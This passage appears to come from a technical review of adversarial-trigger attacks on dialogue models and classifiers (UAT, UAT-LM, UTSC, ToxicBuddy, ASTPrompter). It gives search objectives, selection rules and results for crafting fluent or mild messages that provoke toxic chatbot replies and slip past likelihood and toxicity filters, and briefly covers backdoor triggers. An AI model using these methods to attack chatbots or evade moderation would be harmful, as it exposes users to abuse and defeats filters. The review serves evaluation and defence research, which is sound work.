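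Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear, which is close to the rate for untouched reviews. Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that grammar errors don't explain suspicion, and report that participants saw more errors in texts they took to be genuine.

This last result may come from a mix-up between "yes" and "no" answers. The questionnaire asked whether each text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors. Some of the published figures would make more sense with the answers swapped. Texts from one attack, BERTAttack, have the lowest reported error rate when shown alone (23.7%) but the highest when shown beside the originals (55.4%). Texts from another attack, CLARE, have the highest rate when shown alone (53.8%) and the lowest beside the originals (16.4%). If the answers were swapped, people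 suspected 73% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 45% of those they found grammatical.

In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), by contrast, readers with experience of academic writing struggled to find synonym substitutions in papers, even after learning that an attack had taken place. Length may explain much of the difference, since the reviews in the earlier study had at most 50 words and a paper has thousands.

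The last of these meanings concerns backdoors, where the attacker tampers with a model's training so that it misbehaves when a particular signal appears. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) uses look-alike letters as the signal, which human inspectors can't see but the compromised model reacts to. A backdoor signal can be almost anything, because the attacker trained the model to react to it. A clean model would have no special reaction to that signal, whereas an adversarial trigger works on a model that hasn't been tampered with.

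### Hard cases

A fluent insult can be imperceptible in Mehrabi and colleagues' sense. In an angry exchange about dog breeders, a well-formed sneer at breeders reads naturally, stays on the subject and follows from the earlier turns. Readers will notice that it is rude, but they have no reason to suspect that an automatic search produced it. Of the attacks that Mehrabi and colleagues built with the dialogue model, the strongest produced messages with an average Perspective score of 0.61, above the toxicity threshold of 0.5, and a maximum of 0.93. The weakest, which picks the mildest candidate, averaged 0.10. A toxicity classifier could therefore catch some imperceptible triggers that a likelihood filter lets through.

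The museum sentence fails the definition because it is off topic. A reader would notice the jump but might not recognise it as an attack, since people often change the subject.

Rare but legitimate messages cause the opposite problem. Suppose the terrier's owner writes "Her SOD1 c.118G>A result is N/N", meaning that a genetic test found no copies of a mutation linked to a spinal disease. Fluency partly depends on the reader, so a vet would find this fluent and relevant, while a crowd worker might rate it as unreadable. GPT-2 would probably give it a very high loss, and a filter that flagged it for that reason would raise a false alarm.

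A harmless question, such as "Do they bark a lot?", may also happen to draw abuse. This is plausible because Si and colleagues' two chatbots gave toxic replies to some non-toxic posts. The question is a perfectly imperceptible trigger if an adversary sent it because a search had found that it provokes the chatbot, but it isn't a trigger if a curious dog owner typed it. The words are the same in both cases, so no detector that examines only the message can separate them, and only the chatbot's reply reveals the problem.

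### Natural-sounding triggers for text classifiers

Before anyone applied this definition to chatbots, researchers had tried to make universal triggers for text classifiers read more naturally. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) noticed that simple checks could easily expose the earlier triggers. The words in one gibberish trigger appeared in the training data 14 times on average, compared with 6,700 times for the words in normal film reviews.

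Their solution was to search among the outputs of a text generator instead of among all possible token sequences. They used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress sentences into lists of numbers and reconstruct them, together with a second network that turns random noise into such lists. A noise vector $n$ therefore produces a phrase $t$. The search changes the noise step by step:

$$n_{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(n_0)}\left[\, n_k + \eta \, \nabla_{n_k} \mathcal{L}(F([t; x]), y) \right]$$

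Here $F$ is the classifier, $[t; x]$ is the trigger followed by a review, $y$ is the correct label and $\eta$ is the step size. Each step raises the classifier's loss $\mathcal{L}$. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls the noise back if it has moved further than $\epsilon$ from its starting point $n_0$, because unusual noise produces bad English.

Song and colleagues ran the search from 256 starting points and chose the trigger with the lowest value of $m_1 + 0.05\,m_2$, where $m_1$ is the classifier's accuracy under attack and $m_2$ is the trigger's average GPT-2 loss. With this weight, they accepted up to five percentage points more accuracy for each one-nat reduction in loss.

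The eight-word triggers cut accuracy from 82.6% to 8.6% on negative reviews and from 89.0% to 27.0% on positive ones. Gibberish triggers of the same length cut it further, to 2.9% and 15.5%. Natural wording therefore made the attack weaker, but little of this was due to the GPT-2 term in the final selection step. Dropping that term would have lowered accuracy by less than one point, while raising the loss by about two nats, which multiplies the perplexity by seven to nine. Across the 256 candidates for negative reviews, loss and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (−0.08), so some triggers were both effective and relatively fluent.

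Crowd workers found the new triggers more natural than gibberish ones, but still odd. When they compared a new trigger with a gibberish one, 78% chose the new one as more natural and 11% chose the gibberish. When they judged whole texts one at a time, they called 44% of the new attack texts natural, against 23% of the gibberish ones and 83% of real texts. The workers earned one cent per judgement, so many of the judgements may have been hasty. One of the new triggers, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", is nearly grammatical but makes little sense.

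In a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the new triggers even had a lower average GPT-2 loss than the genuine text. A likelihood filter would have rated them more ordinary than real sentences, but readers in the combined study called half of the attack texts unnatural.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) returned to the original token-by-token search and added two constraints. A part-of-speech filter accepts only three-word triggers in common patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun. The search then maximises the classifier's loss minus 0.00005 times the trigger's GPT-2 perplexity, plus a constant. They report that the classifier's accuracy fell from 91% to 4% on positive reviews and from 89% to 12% on negative ones.

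Arockiaraj and colleagues give little evidence that these triggers are natural, with no human ratings or perplexities for the final triggers. The perplexity term is also weak, since raising perplexity from 50 to 1,050 worsens a trigger's score by only 0.05 points, while the classifier's loss ranges from 0 to 5. The term therefore mostly rules out extreme strings. A trigger can also fit a part-of-speech pattern without making sense, as another of their triggers, "uselessly idiotic teleprompter", does.

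The attack is also limited as evidence of a fault in the classifier, because its triggers can express an opinion. One is "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and there is some reason to classify a favourable review as negative when it follows those words. Simply writing "bad bad bad" in front cut accuracy to 38%. Song and colleagues excluded words that express an opinion, so their attack, though weaker, is better evidence of a fault.

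### Why these triggers stand out in a conversation

A natural phrase in front of a film review only has to look like part of a review. In a dialogue, each turn follows from earlier ones, but a universal trigger has to work in every conversation, so it can't be written to fit a particular one. The sentence about windows would be as out of place in a chat about terriers as the one about museum hours. If an attacker reused it, moderators could also find the same sentence in many unrelated conversations.

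In a user study for *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), participants picked out planted sentences that clashed with the surrounding text, in one case with 97% accuracy. They did worse than chance when the trigger was a topic.

Making a universal trigger more probable doesn't make it fit the conversation. Mehrabi and colleagues tried this with UAT-LM, a version of the UAT search that also rewards triggers with a high probability under a language model, measured as the sum of $\log p(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$ over the trigger's tokens. This term doesn't include the conversation history $h$, so it doesn't reward triggers for staying on the subject. A trigger that fits the conversation has to depend on $h$, so it can't be universal.

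## Generating fluent triggers with the dialogue model itself

Mehrabi and colleagues had the dialogue model itself write the attack message, so that the trigger would depend on the conversation. The model continues the conversation from its history as usual, except that the adversary inserts one word to steer the message towards abuse. They call this method unigram trigger with selection criteria (UTSC) and compared it with the original UAT search and with UAT-LM.

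### The UAT-LM objective

The UAT and UAT-LM triggers in these experiments are six tokens long. Let $t$ be the trigger, $\mathcal{Y}$ a set of toxic target texts and $\theta$ the language model. The UAT search maximises

$$f_{\text{UAT}} = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_i \mid y_{1:i-1}; t, \theta)$$

This differs a little from the 2019 version, in which Wallace and colleagues minimised a sum of $\log(1 - p)$. Raising the probability of a target token from 0.001 to 0.01 improves the newer objective by 2.3 nats but the older one by only 0.009. As written, the newer form therefore gives much more weight to target tokens that are very unlikely under the model.

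UAT-LM adds a second term, the log-probability of the trigger itself:

$$f_{\text{UAT-LM}} = f_{\text{UAT}} + \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \log P(t \mid \theta)$$

Here $\log P(t \mid \theta)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the trigger's tokens, each given the ones before it. It doesn't depend on $y$, so the formula adds the same number once for every target. Mehrabi and colleagues don't explain this repetition, which may be a slip in the notation. It affects how much fluency counts relative to $f_{\text{UAT}}$, which also grows with the number of targets. Suppose there are thirty targets, and a replacement token would raise the log-probability of each by 0.5 nats and lower the trigger's by 6 nats. The printed objective would change by $30 \times 0.5 - 30 \times 6 = -165$, so the search would reject the replacement. If the fluency term appeared only once, the change would be $15 - 6 =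 +9$, and the search would accept it.

Dividing the printed objective by the number of targets makes it easier to interpret. Since $\log P(t) + \log P(y \mid t) = \log P(t, y)$,

$$\frac{f_{\text{UAT-LM}}}{|\mathcal{Y}|} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \log P(t, y \mid \theta)$$

UAT-LM therefore searches for the trigger that forms the most probable passages, on average, when followed by toxic text. The words most likely to come before abuse on the internet are often abusive themselves, which may be why the researchers found that the language-model term made the triggers more toxic as well as more probable.

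Since the objective leaves out the conversation history $h$, the adversary uses the same six tokens in every conversation. UAT-LM still changes one token at a time, which Arockiaraj and colleagues blame for the nonsensical phrases that the original search produces. If two words make sense only as a pair, the search has to accept one while it still looks like a bad choice without the other.

### Writing the message from the history

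Wallace and colleagues noted that longer triggers are more effective but shorter ones are stealthier. UTSC uses the shortest possible trigger, a single token, and the dialogue model generates the rest of the message.

The adversary first runs the ordinary UAT search for one-token triggers, starting from a different word each time, such as "the" or "a". In the experiments, this produced ten candidates per attack. A perfect search would return the same best token from every starting point, so any variety among the triggers comes from the search being approximate.

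The adversary then gives DialoGPT the history $h$ followed by one of these tokens, $u_i$, and lets the model continue. The probability of a continuation $w_1, \dots, w_K$ is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} p(w_k \mid h, u_i, w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})$$

Every factor includes $h$, so the model writes something a Reddit user might say at that point, given that the message opens with $u_i$. The message can stay on topic without an objective term that rewards relevance.

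The planted token makes a message less fluent, but it raises the average loss less in a longer message. Suppose the token has a loss of 12 nats and every other token has a loss of 3.66 nats, which corresponds to ordinary DialoGPT conversation. A ten-token message would then have an average loss of about 4.5 nats, or a perplexity of about 90. A two-token message would have a perplexity of about 2,500.

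Finally, the adversary scores each of the ten candidates with one or more toxicity classifiers. If $x_i$ is the score of candidate $i$, averaged when there are several classifiers, and $T$ is the threshold for calling a message toxic, the three versions of the attack choose as follows:

- UTSC-1 sends the most toxic candidate, $\arg\max_i x_i$.
- UTSC-2 sends the mildest candidate that still counts as toxic, $\arg\min_i \{x_i \mid x_i \geq T\}$. If no candidate reaches the threshold, it sends the most toxic one.
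- UTSC-3 sends the mildest candidate of all, $\arg\min_i x_i$.

Suppose the scores are 0.04, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12, 0.18, 0.25, 0.38, 0.55, 0.64 and 0.81, and the threshold is 0.5. UTSC-1 sends the message with 0.81, UTSC-2 sends the one with 0.55, and UTSC-3 sends the one with 0.04. If the top score had been 0.38, UTSC-1 and UTSC-2 would have sent the same message.

The preference for toxic messages comes from *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, which found that more toxic human-written attacks draw more toxic replies. Mehrabi and colleagues also tried choosing candidates by length, which made no significant difference. They mention perplexity as another possible criterion but didn't test it.

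None of these rules takes the defender's reply into account. The adversary has a copy of the defender and could try all ten candidates on it, but instead uses a message's toxicity to guess how well it will work. Trying them all would probably raise the success rate, so the measured rates likely understate what this kind of attack can achieve.

The paper also lacks a control in which DialoGPT writes ten candidates from the history alone, with no planted token, and the adversary sends the most toxic one. That attack would need only the model's output and a toxicity classifier, whereas the search for planted tokens needs white-box access. Without this control, it is hard to tell how much of UTSC's success comes from the search.

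The researchers provide indirect evidence on this from a comparison for their own defence, in which they masked the planted token and had the defender reply again. Masking removed 75% of the toxic replies to UTSC-1, 50% of those to UTSC-2 and none of those to UTSC-3, as measured by Toxic-bert. The planted token seems to matter a good deal for UTSC-1, though in a quarter of cases the words that DialoGPT added were enough to produce a toxic reply. The figures for the milder attacks may come from very few conversations, since the researchers give only percentages and 50% could be one reply out of two.

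### The experiment

The adversary and the defender were both the small version of DialoGPT. The 50 neutral conversations started from randomly chosen sentences in Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations about encyclopedia topics, and the other 50 started from Reddit discussions. An attack succeeded if the defender's reply to the attack on the third turn was toxic. Mehrabi and colleagues do not report whether the remaining turns stayed hostile.

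Unless stated otherwise, the UTSC adversary averaged the scores of all three classifiers (Toxic-bert, Perspective API and the ParlAI safety classifier) to choose its message. Each classifier then judged the replies separately. The researchers ran each attack once, so their results don't show how much the success rates vary between runs.

For the human evaluation, three crowd workers rated each of the 100 conversations for each of UAT, UAT-LM and UTSC-1, for a total of 900 annotations. The workers had good records on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform and earned 30 cents per task. They rated fluency, relevance and coherence, and said whether the reply was toxic. UTSC-2 and UTSC-3 had no human evaluation.

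Two conversations in the appendix illustrate the attacks. Both start with a sentence about adoring cats, and the defender's first reply is affectionate. In one, the UTSC-1 adversary then sends a two-word message accusing the cat of racism. In the other, the UTSC-3 adversary sends a three-word phrase about disapproval. The defender gives the same answer to both, that it hates cats.

The attacks look less sophisticated in this example than in the averages. Neither message is a full sentence, and the one about disapproval has no obvious link to cats. The reply is hostile, but much milder than the abuse of a racial group in the 2019 GPT-2 experiments. A success rate counts every reply over the threshold equally, so it doesn't show how many toxic replies were this mild.

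### How probable the triggers are

Mehrabi and colleagues measured the perplexity of the attack messages with GPT-2. The average was about $10^7$ for UAT, $10^4$ for UAT-LM and 160 for UTSC-1, compared with 39 for DialoGPT conversations without an attack. The corresponding losses are about 16.1, 9.2, 5.1 and 3.7 nats.

Adding the language-model term cut the average perplexity by a factor of a thousand, but UAT-LM triggers remained far from normal text. Tokens picked at random from GPT-2's vocabulary have an expected loss of at least 10.8 nats, only 1.6 nats above that of UAT-LM triggers. Letting the dialogue model write the message cut perplexity by another factor of about sixty, to roughly four times that of ordinary conversation.

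These averages don't show how many attacks a likelihood filter would catch. If every UTSC-1 message had a perplexity of 160, a filter with a threshold of 1,000 would catch none. If nine in ten had a perplexity of 40 and the tenth had 1,240, the average would still be 160, but the filter would catch one in ten. Short messages like the two-word one about the cat could easily produce a few very high values.

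The researchers say UAT triggers are easy to detect and their own are hard to detect with anomaly detection, but they didn't run a likelihood filter on any of the attacks. They report no detection rate, false-positive rate or AUROC, and no perplexity for UTSC-2 or UTSC-3. It is also unclear whether the perplexity of 39 is for single messages or whole conversations. A whole conversation would tend to have a lower perplexity even if every turn were equally ordinary, because earlier turns help predict later ones. If 39 is for whole conversations, part of the gap between 39 and 160 would come from the difference in context rather than the attack.

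### Human ratings

The crowd workers' ratings matched the perplexity ranking. They rated UTSC-1 higher than UAT and UAT-LM for fluency, relevance and coherence, and most of its fluency ratings were moderate or good. UAT scored very low on all three. Mehrabi and colleagues show these results in charts but don't state the averages in the text.

The workers agreed with each other more about UTSC-1 than about the other attacks. For coherence, Fleiss' kappa was 0.55 for UTSC-1, 0.44 for UAT and 0.47 for UAT-LM. For relevance, the figures were 0.59, 0.48 and 0.46, in the same order. Agreement on fluency differed little (0.51, 0.47 and 0.49).

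The ratings support the claim that UTSC-1 messages fit a conversation better than the older triggers do. They are weaker evidence that the messages are imperceptible. The workers didn't rate any unattacked conversations, so we can't tell whether UTSC-1 messages seemed less natural than DialoGPT's usual output, which can itself be odd. The researchers also didn't ask people to pick out the attack from the other turns, which would have been the most direct test of whether anyone would notice it.

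### How often the attacks worked

For all three attacks, human workers rated the defender's reply toxic in about 20% of their judgements, which is close to the result from Perspective. This is the share of individual ratings, not the share of conversations in which most workers found the reply toxic.

Kappa for the toxicity ratings was 0.53 for UTSC-1. If 20% of ratings are toxic, two workers would agree 68% of the time by chance ($0.2^2 + 0.8^2$), and a kappa of 0.53 implies that they agreed about 85% of the time. Most of that agreement was on harmless replies. When one worker called a reply toxic, a second would agree about 62% of the time ($0.2 + 0.53 \times 0.8$).

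UAT-LM and UTSC-1 had the highest success rates according to Toxic-bert and Perspective, but UAT had the highest according to the safety classifier. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) offers a possible explanation. Its safety classifier was trained to recognise messages that are "not OK" to send to a friendly stranger online, which covers more than toxicity, and it flagged a chatbot's remark about not drinking much wine. On 500 test examples, it found more of the unsafe messages than Perspective or a word list did, but a smaller share of the messages it flagged were actually unsafe. Gibberish triggers that contain loaded words may draw replies that touch on sensitive subjects without being abusive, and such a classifier would count many of these replies as successes.

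UAT-LM did better than UAT on two of the classifiers, even though the UAT search has only one goal to optimise. The search maximises the probability of a fixed set of toxic texts, whereas the experiment counts any toxic reply in a real conversation, so a trigger that does worse in the search can still draw toxic replies more often. Mehrabi and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to the greater toxicity of UAT-LM's triggers.

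They also tested whether the adversary was just exploiting one classifier's quirks. When Toxic-bert alone chose the UTSC-1 messages, the attack still worked according to Perspective and the safety classifier, about as well as when all three classifiers chose them. The attack also transferred when the adversary used other classifiers. The human ratings support the conclusion that the replies really are toxic.

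The attacks worked as well on encyclopedia topics as on the sensitive Reddit ones, and sometimes better. But with 50 conversations of each kind, the standard error of the difference between two rates near 20% is 8 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of topic.

A bigger problem is that Mehrabi and colleagues don't account for the toxic replies DialoGPT sometimes produces when nobody is attacking it. Their charts include a bar for conversations without an attack, but they never state its value in the text or subtract it from the success rates. The effect of an attack is the increase over that baseline. If the baseline were 5%, an attack with a 20% success rate would have added 15 percentage points.

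The researchers also tried to provoke toxic replies from DialoGPT with messages they wrote themselves, and succeeded in 10% of cases, which they describe as in line with the automatic attacks. The comparison is only approximate, because they don't say how many attempts they made and they wrote without a prescribed topic. The automatic method was no less effective than a few people writing messages by hand, and it needed only a consumer graphics card.

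### More toxic messages draw more toxic replies

The appendix gives the average and maximum Perspective scores, over 100 conversations, for the messages each version of UTSC sent and the replies it received. Every version used all three classifiers to choose the message.

| Attack | Message, mean | Message, highest | Reply, mean | Reply, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTSC-1 (most toxic candidate) | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
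| UTSC-2 (mildest toxic candidate) | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| UTSC-3 (mildest candidate) | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

Replies were more toxic when the adversary's message was more toxic. The gap of 0.10 between the replies to UTSC-1 and UTSC-3 is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The pattern may come from DialoGPT's Reddit training data, since Baheti and colleagues found that Reddit users' replies in offensive threads were highly offensive and often agreed with what came before. In the example Mehrabi and colleagues use to illustrate their attack, the adversary says that it hates animals, and the defender agrees and adds that it wants to kill them.

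This creates a trade-off for the adversary, because the strongest version of the attack depends on openly toxic messages, and a defender can run a toxicity classifier on incoming messages as easily as on its own replies. The toxicity scores of UTSC-1 messages had a variance of 0.02. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, nearly four in five messages scored above 0.5, the threshold at which a toxicity filter would stop them.

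UTSC-3 avoids this, because even its most toxic message scored only 0.45. But it is much weaker. Mehrabi and colleagues show its success rate only in charts, but the published mean and variance put a ceiling on it. For any set of scores with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ is below 0.5, Cantelli's inequality gives

$$P(\text{score} \geq 0.5) \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (0.5 - \mu)^2}$$

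The Perspective scores of replies to UTSC-3 had a mean of 0.11 and a variance of 0.01, so at most about 6% of the replies counted as toxic, or 9% allowing for rounding. At least one did, because the highest score was 0.64. For UTSC-2, the variance was 0.02, so at most about 14% counted as toxic, or 17% allowing for rounding. DialoGPT may have produced some or all of the toxic replies to UTSC-3 even if it had been given ordinary messages instead.

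The choice of classifier hardly affected the trade-off for UTSC-1. When only one classifier picked the message, the mean reply score was 0.19 with Toxic-bert, 0.21 with Perspective and 0.20 with the safety classifier. These differences are well within sampling error.

The results for UTSC-2 are harder to interpret. With Perspective as the only classifier, its messages had a mean score of 0.50, equal to the threshold, and a variance of 0.06. UTSC-2 sends a message that scores below 0.5 only if no candidate reaches the threshold, so a fair number of conversations must have had no such candidate. In those cases, UTSC-2 sent the most toxic candidate, as UTSC-1 would.

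The two attacks also appear to have chosen from different sets of candidates. Given the same ten messages, UTSC-2 would never choose one that scored further from 0.5 than UTSC-1's choice. Yet UTSC-2's scores were spread more widely around 0.5 than UTSC-1's, which had a mean of 0.61 and a variance of only 0.02 under the same classifier. Part of the difference between the two attacks may therefore come from which candidates DialoGPT happened to write.

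Jigsaw has retrained Perspective, so the comparison between the three versions of UTSC is more reliable than the absolute numbers, provided the researchers scored all three at around the same time. *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (2023) relies mainly on a safety classifier because of concerns about reproducing Perspective scores.

### Other models and other searches

These experiments tested only one defender, which was weak even by the standards of 2022. That year, Si and colleagues chose the medium version of DialoGPT over the small one because it had better perplexity. The adversary also had an exact copy of the defender, so the results don't show whether a UTSC message written with one model would trigger a toxic reply from another. DialoGPT has had no preference training. Meade and colleagues found that such training made later models much more resistant to gibberish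 triggers.

A later study, which shares an author (Beirami) with the UTSC paper, supports the idea that making triggers more natural needn't weaken them. In *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) searched for prompts that made a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's dialogue model LaMDA reply unsafely. Their search passes the model's reply to a safety classifier and uses gradients through both the classifier and the model to adjust a six-token prompt until the reply scores as less safe. It doesn't use fixed target texts.

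In one variant, Wichers and colleagues added a "realism loss", which, like the extra term in UAT-LM, rewards prompts to which a language model assigns high probability. They produced 200 prompts with each variant and used a separate, larger classifier to judge the replies without the prompts. The share of prompts that were unique and drew an unsafe reply rose from 12% without the realism loss to 62% with it. Measured with Perspective, the share rose from 14% to 61%.

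Part of this gain may come from preventing the search from exploiting the training classifier, since realistic prompts presumably leave less room for strange strings that fool it. The plain version sometimes found prompts that fooled this classifier even though the reply was safe. When the classifiers were given both prompt and reply, the one used in training counted 71% of the plain version's prompts as successful, but the independent one counted only 33%. A variant that hid the prompt from the training classifier also raised success when only the replies were judged, to 57%, without using a realism loss.

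Jain and colleagues had found the opposite with GCG, whose triggers stopped working when the search put too much weight on perplexity. How much fluency weakens a trigger therefore depends on the search method and its goal. A GCG trigger has to overcome a model's training to refuse, while LaMDA and DialoGPT only had to continue a hostile exchange, which probable text can lead to. Wichers and colleagues also tuned each variant, including the strength of the realism loss, over 500 to 1,000 trials, whereas UAT-LM's formula has no adjustable weight.

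In the variant closest to UTSC, a fine-tuned language model wrote the whole prompt. This variant did less well, with 19% of its prompts succeeding when the independent classifier judged the reply alone. It still outperformed a method that trains a prompt-writing model by reinforcement learning (12%) and a set of toxic opening messages that people had written to provoke chatbots (4%). All of these prompts open a conversation, so they didn't have to fit one already under way.

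## Polite or neutral messages that draw toxic replies

Most messages from UTSC-1, the strongest UTSC attack, are toxic enough for a filter on incoming messages to catch, while the mild ones from UTSC-3 rarely worked. Si and colleagues looked for fluent, mild messages that still draw toxic replies. Such messages contain almost nothing for an input filter to detect.

### How often mild messages draw abuse

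They sampled a million posts each from 4chan's politics board and from Reddit, each 5 to 20 words long. The chatbot saw each post on its own and gave one reply. They scored both the post and the reply with Perspective, then used the usual threshold of 0.5 to sort the pairs into four categories. The figures below are shares of all the pairs in each row.

| Source of messages | Chatbot | Toxic message, toxic reply | Toxic message, non-toxic reply | Non-toxic message, toxic reply | Non-toxic message, non-toxic reply |
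|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan politics board | BlenderBot (small) | 3.17% | 24.98% | 5.21% | 66.64% |
| 4chan politics board | TwitterBot | 4.30% | 23.87% | 2.68% | 69.15% |
| Reddit politics | BlenderBot (small) | 1.04% | 14.91% | 0.97% | 83.08% |
| Reddit politics | TwitterBot | 2.09% | 13.86% | 1.46% | 82.59% |
| Reddit movies | BlenderBot (small) | 0.51% | 12.38% | 0.45% | 86.66% |
| Reddit movies | TwitterBot | 1.04% | 11.85% | 0.84% | 86.27% |

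The paper sometimes describes the 5.21% and 2.68% figures as shares of the toxic replies, which understates the result. On the 4chan data, non-toxic posts drew 62% of BlenderBot's toxic replies and 38% of TwitterBot's. These shares are high because non-toxic posts were far more common than toxic ones, even on 4chan. A perfect filter for toxic input would therefore have left most of BlenderBot's toxic replies in place.

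On the four Reddit forums in the study, only 0.45% to 1.46% of pairs combined a non-toxic message with a toxic reply. Subject matter probably explains much of the difference between Reddit and 4chan. The most common words in the 4chan messages that drew toxic replies from BlenderBot concerned race, gender and politics. "Non-toxic" means only that a message scored below 0.5 for toxicity, and many of these messages are loaded questions about an ethnic group or a politician. Others are entirely neutral, such as "What was their conversation about?", which scored 0.05. BlenderBot replied that it was about what a bad person the user is.

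Si and colleagues noticed that many of the provoking messages were questions, and suggest that questions are more likely to draw toxic replies. But they counted questions only among the messages that provoked the chatbot, so the count doesn't show whether questions are rarer among the other messages.

They also grouped the provoking messages into 100 clusters by meaning and found that the clusters with the mildest messages tended to have the most toxic replies. The analysis included only messages that had drawn a toxic reply, so it doesn't show whether milder messages draw toxic replies more often.

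Perspective's errors also affect these figures. In a sample the researchers labelled by hand, only 53% of the texts it flagged were toxic by majority vote, and it flagged 64% of the toxic texts. It flagged a remark that something "just makes you look silly" and missed a claim that the speaker knew no successful people of a particular race. If these percentages also held for the chatbots' replies, the two kinds of error would partly cancel and the true rates would be about 83% of the measured ones ($0.53 / 0.64$), but nearly half of the replies counted as toxic would not be toxic.

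### A generator of mild provocations

An attacker could collect provoking messages by sending a chatbot huge numbers of posts, but an operator may limit how many messages one user can send. Si and colleagues therefore built ToxicBuddy, which learns from chatbots that the attacker can query freely and then writes new messages to send to other chatbots. It needs only black-box access. They fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2 on the non-toxic 4chan posts that had drawn toxic replies, then sampled 3,000 new messages from it.

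The researchers first tested it on the two chatbots that had supplied the training messages. With TwitterBot, 23.47% of the pairs combined a non-toxic message with a toxic reply, nearly nine times the rate for the original posts. With the small BlenderBot, the rate was 2.70%, about half that of the original posts. They suggest that small changes in wording are enough to make an attack on BlenderBot fail.

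Two refinements each raised the TwitterBot rate further. The rate was 32.60% when every message began with one of the 30 most common three-word openings among the provoking posts, and 37.67% when training used only the 25 clusters with the most toxic replies. Both refinements made the messages more alike, which could make them easier to block.

The researchers then sent messages from the TwitterBot version to three chatbots that had not been used in training. For comparison, they used everyday conversation and messages that people had written to provoke chatbots. The table gives the share of message-reply pairs in which the message was non-toxic and the reply was toxic.

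| Messages | BlenderBot (medium) | BlenderBot (large) | DialoGPT (medium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversation | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.00% |
| Written by people to provoke chatbots | 2.01% | 3.50% | 1.69% |
| ToxicBuddy | 3.27% | 6.67% | 8.27% |
| ToxicBuddy, better of the two refinements | 4.03% | 10.57% | 10.70% |

The attack transferred to all three chatbots, but the comparison with human attackers is biased towards ToxicBuddy. A toxic reply counts only if the message was non-toxic, and the human-written messages were more toxic on average (0.42 against 0.22), so more of the toxic replies they drew presumably went uncounted. Measured by the average toxicity of the replies, which avoids this problem, the human-written messages did slightly better than basic ToxicBuddy against the large BlenderBot (0.206 against 0.180) and the medium one (0.152 against 0.142), and worse against DialoGPT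 (0.135 against 0.182). Against the BlenderBots, ToxicBuddy's main advantage was that its messages looked harmless.

The same problem affects a comparison with UAT-LM, which scored 0% against the medium BlenderBot and 2% against DialoGPT. Si and colleagues also adapted UAT-LM to single messages by putting its trigger in front of Reddit text. They didn't test UTSC.

The measured rate of toxic replies also depends on the classifier. A dialogue safety classifier flagged 3.70% of DialoGPT's replies to basic ToxicBuddy messages, while Perspective flagged 8.27%. Some of the published examples of successful attacks are mild. In one, the message asks whether a man had really done anything wrong, and the chatbot answers that he was just being a jerk.

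### Three defences and their costs

Si and colleagues tested three defences, all of which they could apply to the large BlenderBot.

| Messages | No defence | Distillation | Safety filter | Training on SaFeRDialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicBuddy | 6.67% | 3.27% | 0.80% | 2.77% |
| ToxicBuddy, selected clusters | 10.57% | 4.03% | 1.07% | 3.97% |
| ToxicBuddy, fixed openings | 9.90% | 3.97% | 1.23% | 5.73% |

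Distillation trains a smaller model to reproduce the probabilities of a larger one. The distilled model is the medium BlenderBot from the previous table. It has 360 million parameters and the large one has 2.7 billion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of distillation from that of size. The researchers say the distilled model lost little usefulness, because its GPT-2 perplexity on everyday conversation was about the same as the large model's (27.3 against 28.0). Perplexity gives some indication of fluency, but a fluent reply can still be useless.

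The safety filter is a classifier trained to withstand messages written to fool it. It replaces anything it classifies as unsafe with a marker, and the operator decides what the user sees instead. It removed nearly 90% of the successes against the large BlenderBot but only about 65% of those against DialoGPT, where 2.93% of pairs still counted as successes.

Si and colleagues say that the filter greatly reduces usefulness because people who send non-toxic messages don't get a proper answer, but they give no figure for the reduction. A user loses little when the filter blocks an abusive reply, so the loss of usefulness depends mostly on how often it blocks harmless exchanges. They don't report this false-positive rate.

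SaFeRDialogues is a collection of about 10,000 conversations in which someone says something offensive, someone objects, and the conversation recovers. Fine-tuning the large BlenderBot on these conversations cut the attack's success rate by 42% to 62%, and the researchers report no severe loss of usefulness. The training may work less well against an attack like this one because nobody in the conversation has objected to anything yet.

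### Searching for messages a model finds likely

Si and colleagues didn't measure the loss of their messages, and ToxicBuddy's training doesn't explicitly reward low loss. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) made low loss a goal of the search in *ASTPrompter*. They borrowed the idea from adaptive stress testing, which engineers use to find failures that self-driving cars and robots are likely to have in normal operation.

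Let $h$ be the conversation so far, $a$ the adversary's text, $r$ the defender's continuation and $U$ the probability of unsafe content according to Llama Guard 3. The search rewards the adversary with

$$R = \alpha\, U(r) + \zeta\, U(a, r) + \gamma\, \frac{\log p_{\text{defender}}(a \mid h)}{|a|}$$

The first term rewards an unsafe reply. The second rewards an exchange that is unsafe as a whole, including when two pieces of text are harmless separately but harmful together. The third, $-\gamma L(a \mid h)$, is the negative of the conditional loss of the adversary's text, computed using the defender as the scoring model.

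Suppose $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ are 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.25. A text with a loss of 6 nats that brings both unsafety scores to 0.9 receives $1.8 - 1.5 = 0.3$. A text with a loss of 2 nats that brings both scores to only 0.5 receives $1.0 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The search ranks the second text higher because the defender assigns it a much higher probability.

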